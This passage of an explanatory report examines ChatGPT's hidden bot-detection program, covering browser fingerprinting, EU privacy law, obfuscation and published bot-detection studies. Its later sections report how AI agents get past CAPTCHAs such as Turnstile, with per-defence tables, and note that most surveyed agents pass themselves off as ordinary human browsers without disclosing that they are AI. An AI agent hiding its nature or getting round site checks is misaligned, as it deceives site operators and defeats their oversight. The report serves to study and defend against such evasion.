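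But this would be OpenAI's choice, since its engineers could presumably reverse-engineer the program, as one blogger did. If OpenAI wrote the program, it wouldn't need to, because it would already know how to read the results.

### How to find out who wrote the program

Either company could confirm who wrote the program in a short statement. OpenAI could name the author without giving bot operators useful details about the checks.

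Outside researchers could compare the program with Turnstile on an unrelated site. If Turnstile used the same interpreter, with the same 28 kinds of instruction, the design would almost certainly be Cloudflare's. If the interpreters were completely different, that would strengthen the case that OpenAI designed it, although Cloudflare might still have made a special version.

A simpler test is to check the token's length. Cloudflare limits Turnstile tokens to 2,048 characters, so if ChatGPT's token is longer, it can't be a standard Turnstile token. A shorter token wouldn't settle the question, because all 55 readings could fit within that limit. At 20 characters each, for example, they would take up only 1,100.

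The most direct evidence would be whether ChatGPT's server sends the tokens to Cloudflare for verification. Only the two companies can see this, because such a request never passes through the user's browser.

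## What the readings reveal about a user and what privacy law requires

The main program's readings could help a company recognise the same user later, whoever wrote the program. OpenAI and Cloudflare both say they use such data to stop abuse. In the EU, websites generally need a user's consent before they read information from the user's device, and only some security uses are exempt.

### How ordinary readings add up

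Researchers measure in bits how much a reading narrows the search for one user. Each bit halves the number of candidates. If one browser in 1,000 reports a certain graphics card, that reading provides about 10 bits, because halving 1,000 ten times leaves about one. It takes about 33 bits to single out one person among eight billion.

The bits of two readings add up if the readings are independent, meaning that one gives no clue to the other. In practice, readings overlap. A laptop model usually comes with one screen and one or two graphics chips, so a script that already knows the chip learns little more from the screen size. The made-up figures below show how much this can matter:

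| Reading | Share of all browsers | Bits if independent | Share of browsers that match the rows above | Bits it really adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics | 1 in 256 | 8 | 1 in 256 | 8 |
| Screen | 1 in 32 | 5 | 1 in 2 | 1 |
| Fonts | 1 in 64 | 6 | 1 in 8 | 3 |
| All three | | 19 | | 12 |

Among a billion users, about 1,900 would match on 19 bits, and about 244,000 would match on 12.

Neither total could single out one person in the world, but a website also has the visitor's IP address. If 300 people share an address, 12 bits give a 93% chance that a given user's readings are unique among them. The chance would be much lower in an office with 300 identical laptops.

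Approximate location also narrows the search. A city of 800,000 people has one in 10,000 of the world's population, so knowing a user's city gives about 13 bits of information. Adding the 12 bits from the table would leave about 195 people. ChatGPT's location values come from the IP address, so they add nothing while the address stays the same. They become useful when the address changes but the city doesn't, which can happen several times a day on a phone.

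*Byte by Byte* (2025), a paper on detecting fingerprinting scripts, lists browser functions with "high entropy", meaning their results vary a lot between browsers. The list includes WebGL functions that Buchodi also found in ChatGPT's program. Fonts are harder to judge because Buchodi didn't report how many the program tests. If a script learns only whether a font is installed, each font adds at most one bit of identifying information on average, though finding a rare font can add far more. *Beyond the Crawl* (2025) identifies font fingerprinting partly by whether a script tries more than 20 fonts in a drawing area.

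The same paper cites Panopticlick, an early large-scale experiment by Peter Eckersley, in which 83.6% of browsing sessions had a unique fingerprint. A fingerprint is more likely to be unique in a small group, so this figure doesn't mean that 83.6% of people are identifiable worldwide. A browser whose readings carry 19 bits of information has a 98% chance of being unique among 10,000 browsers, but about 1,900 browsers in a billion would share its fingerprint. Scripts have also gained new sources of readings since Panopticlick, including WebGL and audio, so its result can't serve as an estimate for ChatGPT's program.

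A fingerprint also has to stay the same to identify someone later, but a browser update or a second monitor can change it. *What Browsers Do in the Shaders* (2026), a field study of graphics readings, therefore examines both how much the readings differ between participants and whether they repeat when someone returns. The researchers stored a random identifier in each browser to recognise returning participants.

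### The fingerprint kept in the browser

Buchodi reported that ChatGPT's program also saves the fingerprint itself in local storage, where a website can keep data on the user's device between visits. The data normally stays there until the user clears it or, in private browsing, closes the window. Other websites can't read it.

A stored fingerprint could help OpenAI detect bots. For example, if a browser's graphics card appeared to change between two messages sent a minute apart, a program might be inventing the readings. But the fingerprint could also help OpenAI recognise a returning browser.

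OpenAI already has simpler ways to do that. Its *Cookie policy* lists a cookie called "oai-did", which lasts two years and whose name suggests a device ID. It also lists two security cookies that last a year, one from OpenAI and one from Cloudflare. The policy counts local storage as "cookies", but it doesn't list the entry that Buchodi reported. The program may have stopped using that entry since March, or the list may be incomplete.

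The fingerprint adds little to OpenAI's ability to recognise someone who stays logged in or keeps their cookies. It matters more for someone who logs out and deletes everything the site has stored, because their graphics card and screen stay the same. If OpenAI kept the old readings on its servers, it could compare them with the new ones. Buchodi's analysis covers only what happens in the browser, so it can't show whether OpenAI keeps the readings.

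Cloudflare sells large customers a feature that uses bot-detection readings to recognise a device. According to Cloudflare's *Ephemeral IDs*, Turnstile can give a device a short-lived identifier without using cookies or local storage. A shop could use the identifier to notice one device opening 50 accounts from 50 IP addresses. In an earlier version of the page, Cloudflare called these identifiers "temporary device fingerprints".

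The feature also shows how a company can limit such recognition. The identifiers expire within a few days, and the same visitor gets different ones on the sites of different Cloudflare customers. Cloudflare also deliberately keeps them from being completely unique, according to its *Introducing Ephemeral IDs*. There is no public evidence that OpenAI uses this feature or applies similar limits to the fingerprint Buchodi described.

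### Whether the checks read prompts

Buchodi's analysis doesn't show that Cloudflare reads people's conversations, though the post's title could give that impression. The application data Buchodi lists doesn't include the text of prompts, and the behaviour monitor can time key presses without recording the letters.

OpenAI has to receive every prompt for ChatGPT to answer it, so whether the bot check reads prompts matters more for Cloudflare. But because Cloudflare delivers ChatGPT's pages, prompts probably pass through its network even when no check runs. A hidden program in the browser would be a roundabout way for the company to read them.

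Cloudflare states in its documentation that Turnstile doesn't access users' communications or anything they enter on a page. Another copy of the page lacks this statement, but it comes from a separate version of the documentation site, so it doesn't show exactly when or why Cloudflare added the statement to the live page.

### Whether the readings feed advertising

Buchodi's analysis contains no evidence that the readings help OpenAI target ads. However, OpenAI shows ads to people on its Free plan and on Go, a paid plan, and its privacy policy doesn't rule out using the readings to target those ads.

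OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, which the company updated in August 2026, sets out the data it may use for each purpose and the legal basis it relies on. These entries matter most here:

| Purpose | Data listed | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing fraud and misuse | Device information, logs, usage data, cookies and other data | Legal obligation or legitimate interests |
| Personalised ads | Device information, account information, usage data and content such as chats | Consent |
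| Generic ads | Location, time of day, device type and the current chat | Legitimate interests |

"Legitimate interests" is a legal basis that lets a company use personal data without consent if it has a good reason that outweighs the effect on people's rights. Preventing fraud is a common example.

Device information, as defined in the policy, includes the device's name, operating system, identifiers and browser, so it could cover some of the program's readings. OpenAI lists this category under both fraud prevention and personalised ads. It doesn't explain in the policy whether it keeps readings from bot checks separate from its advertising system.

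OpenAI would have little reason to combine the bot-detection readings with advertising data. A user's request to compare tents is far more useful for choosing an ad than the model of their graphics card. A generic ad might depend on whether the user has a phone or a laptop, but browsers already include that information in their ordinary requests.

OpenAI also has better-documented tools for its own marketing, which don't require a hidden challenge program. Its cookie policy lists marketing cookies on ChatGPT's site from Google, Meta, TikTok and several other companies. OpenAI's *US privacy policy*, from September 2026, says the company shares limited information with some marketing partners to promote its products on other sites.

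OpenAI could remove the doubt by promising to use the readings only for security. Cloudflare has made a similar promise for Turnstile, stating that it doesn't collect data for ad retargeting, which means showing people ads based on sites they visited earlier.

OpenAI says it uses approximate location to detect unusual logins and to give more accurate answers. Its cookie policy lists cookies called "oai-ip-city" and "oai-ip-country" under "service functionality" rather than security. A person who asks for a good restaurant may welcome location-based answers, but the same city value can be used both to check for bots and to provide product features.

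OpenAI doesn't state a fixed limit on how long it keeps security data. It says it may keep personal data longer when it needs to deal with fraud and abuse, and that the period depends on factors such as how sensitive the data is.

### Who is responsible for the data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. If a dentist stores patient records with a cloud company, the dentist is the controller and the cloud company is the processor.

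In its privacy addendum for Turnstile, Cloudflare describes itself as both, depending on the purpose:

| Purpose | Cloudflare's role | Who chooses the legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting a customer's website | Processor | The website's operator |
| Improving Turnstile's bot detection | Controller | Cloudflare, which relies on legitimate interests |

If ChatGPT's program is a version of Turnstile, a user in Lyon should ask OpenAI how the program assessed their browser, and Cloudflare how the same readings helped improve Turnstile.

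The addendum's examples of the data Turnstile processes don't include graphics, screen or font readings, but the list isn't complete. Cloudflare says it can't directly identify anyone from this data, but that doesn't rule out a customer such as OpenAI identifying someone by linking the data to an account.

If OpenAI wrote the program, Cloudflare's addendum doesn't apply to it, and users have only OpenAI's privacy policy to consult. In that case, OpenAI Ireland Limited is the controller for people in the EU. They can ask it for a copy of their personal data and object to processing that relies on legitimate interests. A user's data request might reveal more about what OpenAI keeps than further study of the program would.

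### The EU rule on reading from a device

The ePrivacy Directive matters here as well as the GDPR. Its Article 5(3), the reason for Europe's cookie banners, requires consent before anyone stores information on a user's device or accesses information already stored there. This rule applies even if the information isn't personal data, and a legitimate interest doesn't remove the need for consent.

There are two exceptions. The first covers storage or access whose only purpose is to transmit a communication. The second covers what is strictly necessary to provide an online service the user has explicitly requested. For example, an online shop doesn't need consent for a cookie that remembers what is in the basket.

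The directive dates from 2002, and regulators have since explained how it applies to newer techniques. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, published draft guidelines in 2023. According to the law firm Hunton, the draft stated that Article 5(3) covers device fingerprinting and can apply when a website reads information, even if it stores nothing. The EDPB (2024) adopted the final version in October 2024.

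On this view, the rule almost certainly covers the program's graphics, screen and font readings, and the fingerprint it saves in local storage. The rule probably also covers the application data. OpenAI's own server had just sent much of that data to the browser, but the program still reads it on the user's device and sends a result back. It is less clear whether the rule covers the IP address, which every website receives automatically. Hunton says the draft covered only certain kinds of IP tracking.

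The dispute is therefore mainly about whether the checks are strictly necessary. Regulators and courts have considered this for Google's reCAPTCHA.

France's data protection authority, CNIL, fined the scooter rental company Cityscoot €125,000 for several violations, most notably tracking its customers' location almost constantly. Another violation involved reCAPTCHA, which Cityscoot used when customers created an account, logged in or recovered a password. The National Law Review reported that CNIL found that reCAPTCHA collected information about customers' hardware and software and sent it to Google for analysis, and that Cityscoot should have obtained their consent.

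Cityscoot had argued that reCAPTCHA was strictly necessary for the login its customers requested. The privacy company Wide Angle calls this argument partly correct, because EU regulators accept that some login and security cookies don't need consent. But the regulators also say that a website mustn't use a login to collect data for other purposes.

Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a stricter view. According to CCM19's *BVwG Austria judgment on Google reCAPTCHA*, the court decided that a website could operate without reCAPTCHA, so its owner needed consent to use it. CCM19 sells consent-management software, so it has an interest in broad readings of such decisions. Proliance's *reCAPTCHA & Data Privacy* notes that critics found the court's view too narrow, because reCAPTCHA may stop bots better than simpler tools.

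### Whether ChatGPT's checks are strictly necessary

Neither decision settles the matter for ChatGPT, and no regulator appears to have ruled on its checks. OpenAI could point to two important differences. A contact form still works if a bot fills it in, although the owner gets spam, whereas each question a bot asks a chatbot uses computing power, which can leave less for the people who asked for the service. And if OpenAI wrote the program and keeps the readings to itself, then unlike Cityscoot, it isn't sending them to an outside advertising company.

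The timing also helps OpenAI, because the token accompanies a message the user has chosen to send. This links the check directly to a service they explicitly requested. Taking the same readings from everyone who opened the home page would be harder to defend.

The main argument against OpenAI is that "strictly necessary" means more than useful. OpenAI has other defences, such as rate limits and systems that look for linked accounts, and it hasn't published evidence that these would be inadequate without the browser readings. Requiring everyone to log in would also make the checks less necessary, but it would force people to identify themselves, which would work against the rule's purpose of protecting privacy.

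The purpose of the checks also matters. A user who asks for a recipe benefits if OpenAI keeps bots from using up its capacity, but gains much less if OpenAI stops a competitor from copying its model through distillation. If the checks are partly meant to prevent distillation, OpenAI would have trouble arguing that checks for that purpose are necessary to provide the recipe.

Cloudflare calls the data that Turnstile collects "strictly necessary" for detecting bots, but it also uses the data to improve the product for all its customers. ChatGPT can answer a user's question without helping Cloudflare detect future bots. Cloudflare could reply that a bot test soon stops working if nobody improves it, but a regulator might still treat the improvement as a separate purpose that requires consent.

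The answer may also differ between the parts of the check:

- **Application state.** This is probably the easiest part to justify. It tests whether ChatGPT's page is open, and the names on Buchodi's list reveal little about the person using it.
- **Graphics, screen and fonts.** These help expose imitation browsers, but they can also help identify a device. OpenAI would have to explain why it needs the whole set.
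- **The stored fingerprint.** This is the hardest part to justify, because it stays on the device after ChatGPT has answered the message.

It is a little odd that the application-state check attracted the most attention, since the ordinary browser readings are a bigger privacy problem.

OpenAI's case for the checks is strongest with logged-out users, because the company has few other ways to limit them, and weakest with subscribers who have used the same device for years. A court could therefore accept the checks for some people and reject them for others.

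If the exception didn't apply, OpenAI would have to ask for consent, and users would have to be free to refuse. But a bot could refuse too, so ChatGPT would need another test for everyone who said no, such as a visible puzzle or a login. Someone who minds the hidden readings might prefer to have that choice, but most people would probably see the request as one more banner to dismiss.

### Reform in the EU and the UK

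The EU is rewriting these rules as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed moving the consent rule for personal data from the ePrivacy Directive into the GDPR. The proposal included a security exception that could have made checks like ChatGPT's easier to defend.

Digital rights groups and the software industry disagree about how broad that exception should be. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, wants to ban fingerprinting and long-lasting identifiers wherever a website cites security as its reason for not asking for consent. The software industry group BSA wants no consent requirement for low-risk uses such as security and fraud detection. It would also let websites rely on any legal basis in the GDPR, including legitimate interests. EDRi's version could make the stored fingerprint illegal without consent, while BSA's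 would probably allow the whole set of checks.

EU governments agreed on their position on 21 October 2026 and announced it in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They deleted the Commission's proposed new GDPR articles on cookies, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). Their text instead has a closed list of six purposes that don't require consent, including measuring ads that depend only on the page someone is reading. A website would also have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again.

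A closed list would make the wording of any security exception matter a lot. An exception that covered only the security of the user's device, for example, wouldn't help a company protect its servers from bots. If the exception covered the security of the service, OpenAI would still have to show that collecting answers with a script threatens that security and not just the company's profits.

The governments' position may also affect whether the readings count as personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the governments want to keep the GDPR's existing definition. Rijo describes their version as "relative", meaning that the same data can be personal for one company and not for another. OpenAI can link a logged-in user's readings to an account, so they would be personal data for OpenAI. A supplier that couldn't link the readings to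 anyone might be able to argue that they weren't personal data for it. Article 5(3) would apply in both cases because it isn't limited to personal data.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament must adopt its own position before negotiations can begin. Cornelißen expects it to do so in February 2027, citing the German news site netzpolitik.org in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). According to a progress report from the Council of the EU, the heads of the EU's governments called in March 2026 for an agreement by the end of 2026. That deadline now looks impossible to meet, so the existing rule will continue to apply to ChatGPT for some time.

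The UK kept its version of the rule after leaving the EU and has already passed a reform. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lists preventing or detecting fraud in connection with a service the user has requested as an example of what can be strictly necessary for that service. This helps OpenAI with stolen accounts and payment cards. A student's script that sends ChatGPT 20 questions breaks OpenAI's terms, but it is less clear that it would count as fraud.

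## Whether a program that can be read still stops bots

Buchodi's analysis raises doubt about whether OpenAI's checks stop bots, because the key to the scrambled program is sent with the program. If they don't, OpenAI would find it harder to call them necessary. In the thread under MyNameIsNickT's comment, one user argued that anyone who knows what a browser-side check looks for can defeat it. Another wrote that determined people would always manage to automate ChatGPT, especially when the protections were so easy to decrypt, and that meanwhile ordinary users' computers had to do the extra work.

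The usual answer is that obfuscation only has to make bots more expensive and give defenders some time, even if it can't keep anyone out for good. A user in the same thread made a similar argument about a different defence, saying that nobody can prevent abuse completely, but making it expensive enough solves the problem in almost all cases.

### What obfuscation can buy

Because the server sends a new program with each message, OpenAI can change the checks at any time. If it added a test of the browser's sound functions, the test would run with the next message anyone sent, and a bot that supplied only the old readings would start to fail. Its operator would have to notice the failures and then find the cause.

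An operator who had already written a translator for the program's private instruction format could find the new test quickly. OpenAI could change the format too, which would take more work but make the translator useless.

The cost of keeping up with changes to the detection program depends on how many bot operators share it. In the earlier example, a script's operator saves about $2,600 a month by not paying for the API. If a programmer charging $100 an hour needs ten hours to work out each change, one change a month reduces the saving to $1,600, and three turn it into a loss of $400. But if a seller does the work once for 100 customers, each customer's share for three changes is $30.

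This kind of sharing is realistic, since one commenter described getting past Cloudflare's tests as "a whole industry". AI models that can analyse code probably also reduce the work each round takes. Obfuscation therefore works better against someone working alone than against the customers of a professional service.

### Secrecy, old tokens and detection

Sending a new scrambled program with each message can help keep the list of checks secret, stop people from reusing old tokens, and detect bots.

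Buchodi's analysis weakened secrecy more than the program's other defenses. Anyone can now read the names of dozens of properties that the program looked up in March, including the three from ChatGPT's app. The list will become less accurate as OpenAI changes the program, but someone could update it by repeating the analysis.

A server can prevent the reuse of tokens without keeping the program secret. Suppose the program for one message contains the number 5,812, and the server accepts only a token that includes it. The same token will fail if someone copies it to a second message, because the server now expects 3,047. The rule works even if everyone can read both numbers. Buchodi tested no bots, so the analysis doesn't show whether ChatGPT's server enforces such a rule.

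A token might also need to match the message itself. Mike Hearn wrote in the thread that once a page has sent an action to the anti-abuse service for checking, the user mustn't be able to change it. Otherwise someone could get approval for "hello" and then submit something else.

To avoid detection, a bot has to return convincing values, which takes more than knowing which properties the program checks. Buchodi's list names the graphics properties, for example, but not the combinations of values that suggest a bot. OpenAI makes that judgement on its own servers, where Buchodi couldn't see it. The list still saves a bot's maker some guesswork.

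### The comparison with Google

In the Google system whose first version Hearn says he developed, the program calculates its key from the browser's environment instead of receiving it.

Hearn didn't explain the details, but such a program might carry out several operations in the browser, combine the results into a key and use that key to unscramble its next part. If any result were wrong, the key would be wrong too, and the next part would not unscramble correctly.

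Google's method makes a program harder to study. Someone who records a ChatGPT exchange can decrypt the program later, on any computer, without opening a browser. With Google's method, they would need a real browser or an extremely accurate imitation to see the next part of the program. A wrong key also wouldn't help a bot's maker work out which operation went wrong.

The method doesn't stop anyone from studying the program in a real browser, and it might reject a real person whose browser behaves unusually. Hearn's comparison shows that ChatGPT's program is easier to read than it had to be, but he gave no figures for how many bots Google's system stopped, so the comparison doesn't show whether ChatGPT's program catches fewer.

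### How well commercial bot detection works

Even a perfectly secret application-state check would miss a program that drives a real browser, so OpenAI needs other evidence to detect one.

One user in the thread had a browser extension that could operate web pages in tabs that were already open. They argued that a website couldn't tell whether they or the extension had typed a request. But in another comment, they said they were too afraid to use it on ChatGPT because OpenAI might detect it and close their account. A check can therefore deter some people who doubt that it works.

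Buchodi's analysis gives no detection rate, and no published study appears to have measured one for ChatGPT's checks. The closest evidence comes from tests of other systems, including Turnstile.

*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* describes an experiment on websites that the researchers set up with different defences. In January and February 2026, they visited the sites with six ordinary bot programs and six AI agents. They ran the agents with various models and settings, which made 16 set-ups in all.

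| Defence | Ordinary programs stopped (of 6) | Agent set-ups stopped (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Turnstile | 6 | 2 |
| reCAPTCHA version 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Prosopo, another CAPTCHA | 6 | 10, and 2 more ran out of time |
| Anubis, which uses proof of work | 3 | 0 |
| Cloudflare's free bot-fighting and AI-blocking features | 0 | 3 |
| Turnstile and those features, plus robots.txt and a filter for known bot names | 6 | 6 |

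People who opened the sites by hand passed every test. Three of the ordinary programs control real browsers, and Turnstile stopped all three, so a bot can fail even if it can start a web app. Agents were much harder to stop, partly because they can respond to challenges that a fixed script wasn't written to handle. The table counts set-ups, several of which used the same agent, so it doesn't show what share of real bot traffic each defence would stop.

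The agents were easier to recognise than to block. The researchers trained classifiers on network and browser readings, and these identified the kind of visitor correctly 99.3% of the time. Settings meant to disguise an agent often made it more conspicuous. However, all the human visits came from the researchers' own two Linux computers, so the data lacked the variety of devices that real users have.

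When Wang and colleagues tested their behaviour-based classifier on a new kind of task, its score fell from 0.999 to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser readings kept the score above 0.93. Behaviour-based detection may be easier on ChatGPT, since most visitors do much the same thing there. They type or paste a message and read the answer.

Bots that their sellers advertise as undetectable are a harder test. Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *FP-Inconsistent*, bought traffic from 20 such sellers and sent it to a website with two commercial detectors. Of the 507,080 requests, DataDome, which advertised 99% accuracy, detected 55.44%, and BotD, which advertised 99.5%, detected 47.07%. The advertised figures could still be true of ordinary traffic, which includes people and simpler bots.

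The results varied widely between sellers. DataDome caught about 97% of the requests from one seller and less than 20% of those from another, although each sent between 26,000 and 29,000. A system's average detection rate is therefore a poor predictor of how it will do against a particular operator.

Venugopalan's team then looked for combinations of readings that no real device would produce. The resulting rules would have raised DataDome's detection rate to about 77%, but they also flagged about 3% of traffic from real users. The team collected its bot traffic in late 2023, from bots that only had to open a page. A bot on ChatGPT has to send a message, which gives a detector more to examine.

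Many websites don't block bots even when the bots make no attempt to hide. Gundelach and colleagues opened the front pages of 10,000 popular sites with four undisguised automated browsers. About 15% of the sites blocked the headless version of Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, and about 7% blocked each of the other three. The share of sites that blocked at least one of the browsers varied by hosting network, from 37% on Cloudflare's to 26% on Akamai's and 5% on Google's.

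These low rates don't necessarily mean that detection failed. A shop may let bots read its front page, and it may test visitors only when they log in or pay. Similarly, ChatGPT could let a bot load the page and then refuse its first message.

The Turnstile results suggest that silent checks can stop most simple programs and push determined operators towards more capable ones, such as AI agents. These cost more to run because they need a language model as well as a full browser. The researchers who tested Turnstile think this cost limits large-scale use to well-funded operators for now, though they expect it to fall. A company copying ChatGPT's answers through thousands of accounts could probably afford to use agents, but someone looking for a free API might not.

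### Programs that identify themselves

Sites would have fewer visitors to classify if legitimate programs identified themselves, as OpenAI's cloud browser does by signing its requests. A valid signature requires OpenAI's private key, so another program can't impersonate the browser just by copying its name.

The request never includes the private key, so OpenAI can publish the whole method without weakening it. ChatGPT's hidden program can't be protected this way, because the user's browser has to unscramble it.

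According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, Cloudflare lists the browser as a "signed agent" and verifies its signatures automatically. Site owners on Cloudflare can add a rule to allow it. Akamai and the security company HUMAN also recognise the browser, and sites hosted by Vercel need no extra settings.

Of the 30 agents that *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined, only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Six presented themselves much like ordinary people's browsers, and 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Wang and colleagues found that even Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent, didn't take part in the signing system.

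Developers may have less reason to identify their agents if agents that identify themselves get blocked while others pass as people. Manus, the only agent that Cloudflare fully blocked in Wang's study, was listed in Cloudflare's public directory of verified bots, so the block probably relied on Manus identifying itself. In the other experiment, Turnstile stopped two set-ups, including ChatGPT Agent, which the page never finished checking.

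A signature also proves only who is responsible for a request. *Proof-of-Agentness* notes that an ordinary script can use an agent's signed identity. For example, a company could register a shopping assistant and then use the assistant's signature on a script that copies every price in a shop, though the shop would at least know whom to block.

Signing could let OpenAI admit selected programs to ChatGPT's website, such as an agent that operates the site for a disabled user. It wouldn't replace the hidden checks, because OpenAI's terms prohibit automated extraction from the website, so a bot operator who wants free answers has no reason to sign anything.

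### Vouching for a device or a person

With attestation, an organisation that the website trusts vouches for the visitor or their device. Device attestation typically uses a secret key in a protected chip to confirm that a phone or computer is genuine. ChatGPT's Android app reportedly uses a Google service with a similar purpose. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* suggests that websites may rely more on hardware-backed methods in future.

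Device attestation doesn't depend on keeping a list of checks secret, and a site that trusted it would have less need to inspect a visitor's graphics card and fonts. But a genuine device can still run a bot. An operator could buy 50 cheap phones, though they would cost more than running 50 browser windows on a rented server.

It can also exclude people whose devices don't qualify. In the thread under MyNameIsNickT's comment, users discussed a keyboard app that certifies messages typed on Apple devices. One had an iPhone 4 with old software and used a modified version of Android without Google's attestation service. Others warned that such a system stops being optional once websites require it, and that whoever controls the device could refuse to vouch for its owner.

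Personhood attestation would certify that the visitor is human. A user called quotemstr proposed doing this with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a fact without revealing anything else. For instance, an office might check a woman's passport and give her a digital credential. When she opened ChatGPT, her browser would prove she had a valid credential without revealing which one. OpenAI wouldn't learn her name, and the office wouldn't learn that she used ChatGPT.

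A user called ctoth replied by asking "Who attests? What happens when someone can't get attested?" and said the cryptography wasn't the problem. They also expected such a system to spread from proving that someone is human to proving their age or criminal record, until employers required it. quotemstr thought it lazy to assume that every scheme would end this way, and wanted a free, open-source system with several competing providers. Competition would stop one company from deciding who counts as human, but a person without a passport or other documents might fail with every provider.

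Choosing a provider would be awkward for OpenAI because its chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded World, which scans people's eyes with a device called the Orb to certify that they are human. One commenter sarcastically suggested making ChatGPT free only for people who let the Orb scan them.

People could also sell their proofs. Another commenter offered to supply theirs to bots for $1 each time. At that price, a proof would be well worth buying if it covered a month of unlimited use, but would cost far more than the answer was worth if it covered a single message. OpenAI could instead allow each credential 20 free questions a day. This would limit use per person even for logged-out visitors, which OpenAI can't do with IP addresses.

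Some users preferred a system without a central provider, in which people meet and vouch for each other. If someone used their certification to run bots, others could withdraw their trust and shut out all the bots at once. The person could sell a certification, but would have to meet people and rebuild a reputation to get another. This would work best for people who already know someone in the network, and a newcomer in a small town might have nobody to vouch for them.

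## How often the checks hinder real users

The body of Buchodi's post doesn't demonstrate that Cloudflare must read the app's state before anyone can type in ChatGPT. The title implies this, which would mean that the checks delay every user.

### Whether the page blocks typing

A Hacker News user asked the OpenAI employee whether the checks blocked typing or only sending messages. The user had sometimes had to wait seconds to type, though the wait had become shorter. The employee didn't answer. A bot check may not have caused the wait, because the browser also has to download and start the app before the page works properly.

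Mike Hearn's reason for blocking typing was that early typing would make a missing record a weaker sign of a bot. For example, if 10,000 bots sent no record, and 20,000 people's records were also missing because they started typing before the monitoring script was ready, only a third of the missing records would come from bots. Making everyone wait for the script would leave only the bots' records missing.

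Others in the thread under MyNameIsNickT's comment suggested delaying only the sending, which would also solve this. Someone who pressed Enter too early would see nothing happen until the check finished, and the server would still receive a record with every real message. Hearn objected that JavaScript has to observe the typing. Another user pointed out that JavaScript is already running when the page contacts Cloudflare, so it can record key presses while it waits for the reply. Hearn then said he hadn't looked at the exact order of events in ChatGPT.

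His argument justifies a short wait while the script loads, but it gives no reason to keep the text box blocked until a server replies.

A simple timing test would settle what the page does. A tester would delay the reply to the check by ten seconds, leave everything else at normal speed and start typing as soon as the text box appeared. The likely results are:

| Typing | Sending | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
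| Works at once | Works at once | The check delays neither |
| Works at once | Waits about ten seconds | The check delays only sending |
| Waits about ten seconds | Waits too | The post's title is correct |

The tester would need to try several accounts, because OpenAI doesn't send everyone the same version of the page. Nobody seems to have published such a test. The quick call that performance.dev saw after the visitor pressed Enter means the checks delayed sending slightly by July, but it doesn't show whether they blocked typing in March.

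### Delays and lag

MyNameIsNickT called the effect on most people negligible and said that only "a very small percentage" may notice a slight delay from extra checks. He gave no figures, but said his team monitors how long the page takes to load and the first piece of an answer takes to appear.

One user replied that measurements like these would miss the time people lose to a blocked text box. Suppose the box stays blocked for two seconds after the page has loaded, and the answer starts one second after the user presses Enter. OpenAI would record a normal loading time and a one-second wait, neither of which includes the two lost seconds. OpenAI could measure this delay by recording when the box appears and when it first accepts text.

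Many of the complaints about speed probably have nothing to do with bot checks. Some Hacker News users found long conversations slow, including one with a recent iPhone and MacBook. Another waited seconds for each character to appear, and resorted to writing the message in a code editor and pasting it in. A third said Safari froze for a few seconds whenever a question ran onto a new line.

The proof-of-work puzzle is an unlikely cause of typing lag, since it is usually very quick and accompanies a message, not each letter. The behaviour monitor responds to every key press, but it would do so in a new conversation too. A page that displays 200 messages has more to manage than one that displays two. Users can test this by typing the same sentence in a long conversation and a new one. If only the long one lags, the page is a more likely cause than the checks.

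### What a small error rate means

A false positive can do much more harm than a short delay, because it may keep a real person out. OpenAI hasn't published its false-positive rate. As an illustration, if ChatGPT had 100 million daily users and the checks wrongly stopped 0.1% of them, that would be 100,000 people a day.

The harm also depends on whether the errors keep affecting the same people. If each message had a 0.1% chance of failing at random, someone who sent 300 messages a month would have a 26% chance of at least one failure, and a second try would probably work. But if the errors always affected the same 0.1% of users, those people could never use ChatGPT, and nobody else would notice a problem. The second pattern is probably closer to reality, because an unusual browser gives much the same readings every time.

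MyNameIsNickT said that OpenAI continuously evaluates "precision" to minimise false positives. In statistics, precision is the share of flagged visitors who are bots, and it can be high even when the checks stop many people. If the checks stopped 9.9 million bots and 100,000 people in a day, their precision would be 99%. The share of real people stopped would be a better measure of whether the checks are fair.

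Bacevicius and colleagues say the main measure in Cloudflare's own tests is the percentage of challenges that visitors complete. This isn't an error rate either, because an incomplete challenge may come from a bot or from a person who gave up. Their research with eight participants in eight countries suggests that some people give up needlessly. When an error appeared on a red background, participants assumed the worst, even if a retry would have solved the problem. Cloudflare has since redesigned the messages.

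User reports can't establish how often the checks hinder real users, because people who have no trouble rarely write about it. The reports also conflict. One ChatGPT Pro subscriber on Hacker News often had trouble or got timeout errors when using Mullvad's VPN, even while logged in. Another user had no problem with a VPN and Firefox's strict anti-fingerprinting setting. The two may have used VPN servers with different reputations, and a slow VPN connection can cause timeouts by itself. A third person had cancelled their subscription almost two years earlier because ChatGPT kept making them solve puzzles.

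A visible test can deter someone who would probably pass it. The user in *Windows Client Issuing Cloudflare Challenge* saw a Cloudflare test every time they started the ChatGPT app, but hadn't ticked the box. They had never seen such a test in ChatGPT and were wary of it, particularly since the website and phone app still worked normally.

### The WebGL dispute

In May 2026, a dispute about Turnstile on other websites showed how hard it can be to find the cause of a false positive. In hacktivis.me's *Cloudflare Turnstile requiring fingerprintable WebGL* (2026), the developer of BadWolf, a small browser, complained that Turnstile had been endlessly repeating its test for about a week, keeping them out of quite a few sites. Turnstile's test page showed the message "WebGL renderer info is spoofed", which means that the browser was accused of giving false information about its graphics hardware.

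BadWolf uses WebKitGTK, a version of Safari's engine common on Linux. To protect privacy, WebKit gives every website the same fixed description of the graphics hardware. Cloudflare explained on the test page that blocking or randomising fingerprinting makes a browser look like a bot hiding its identity, and advised visitors to allow fingerprinting temporarily. The developer couldn't easily do this because the protection is part of WebKit.

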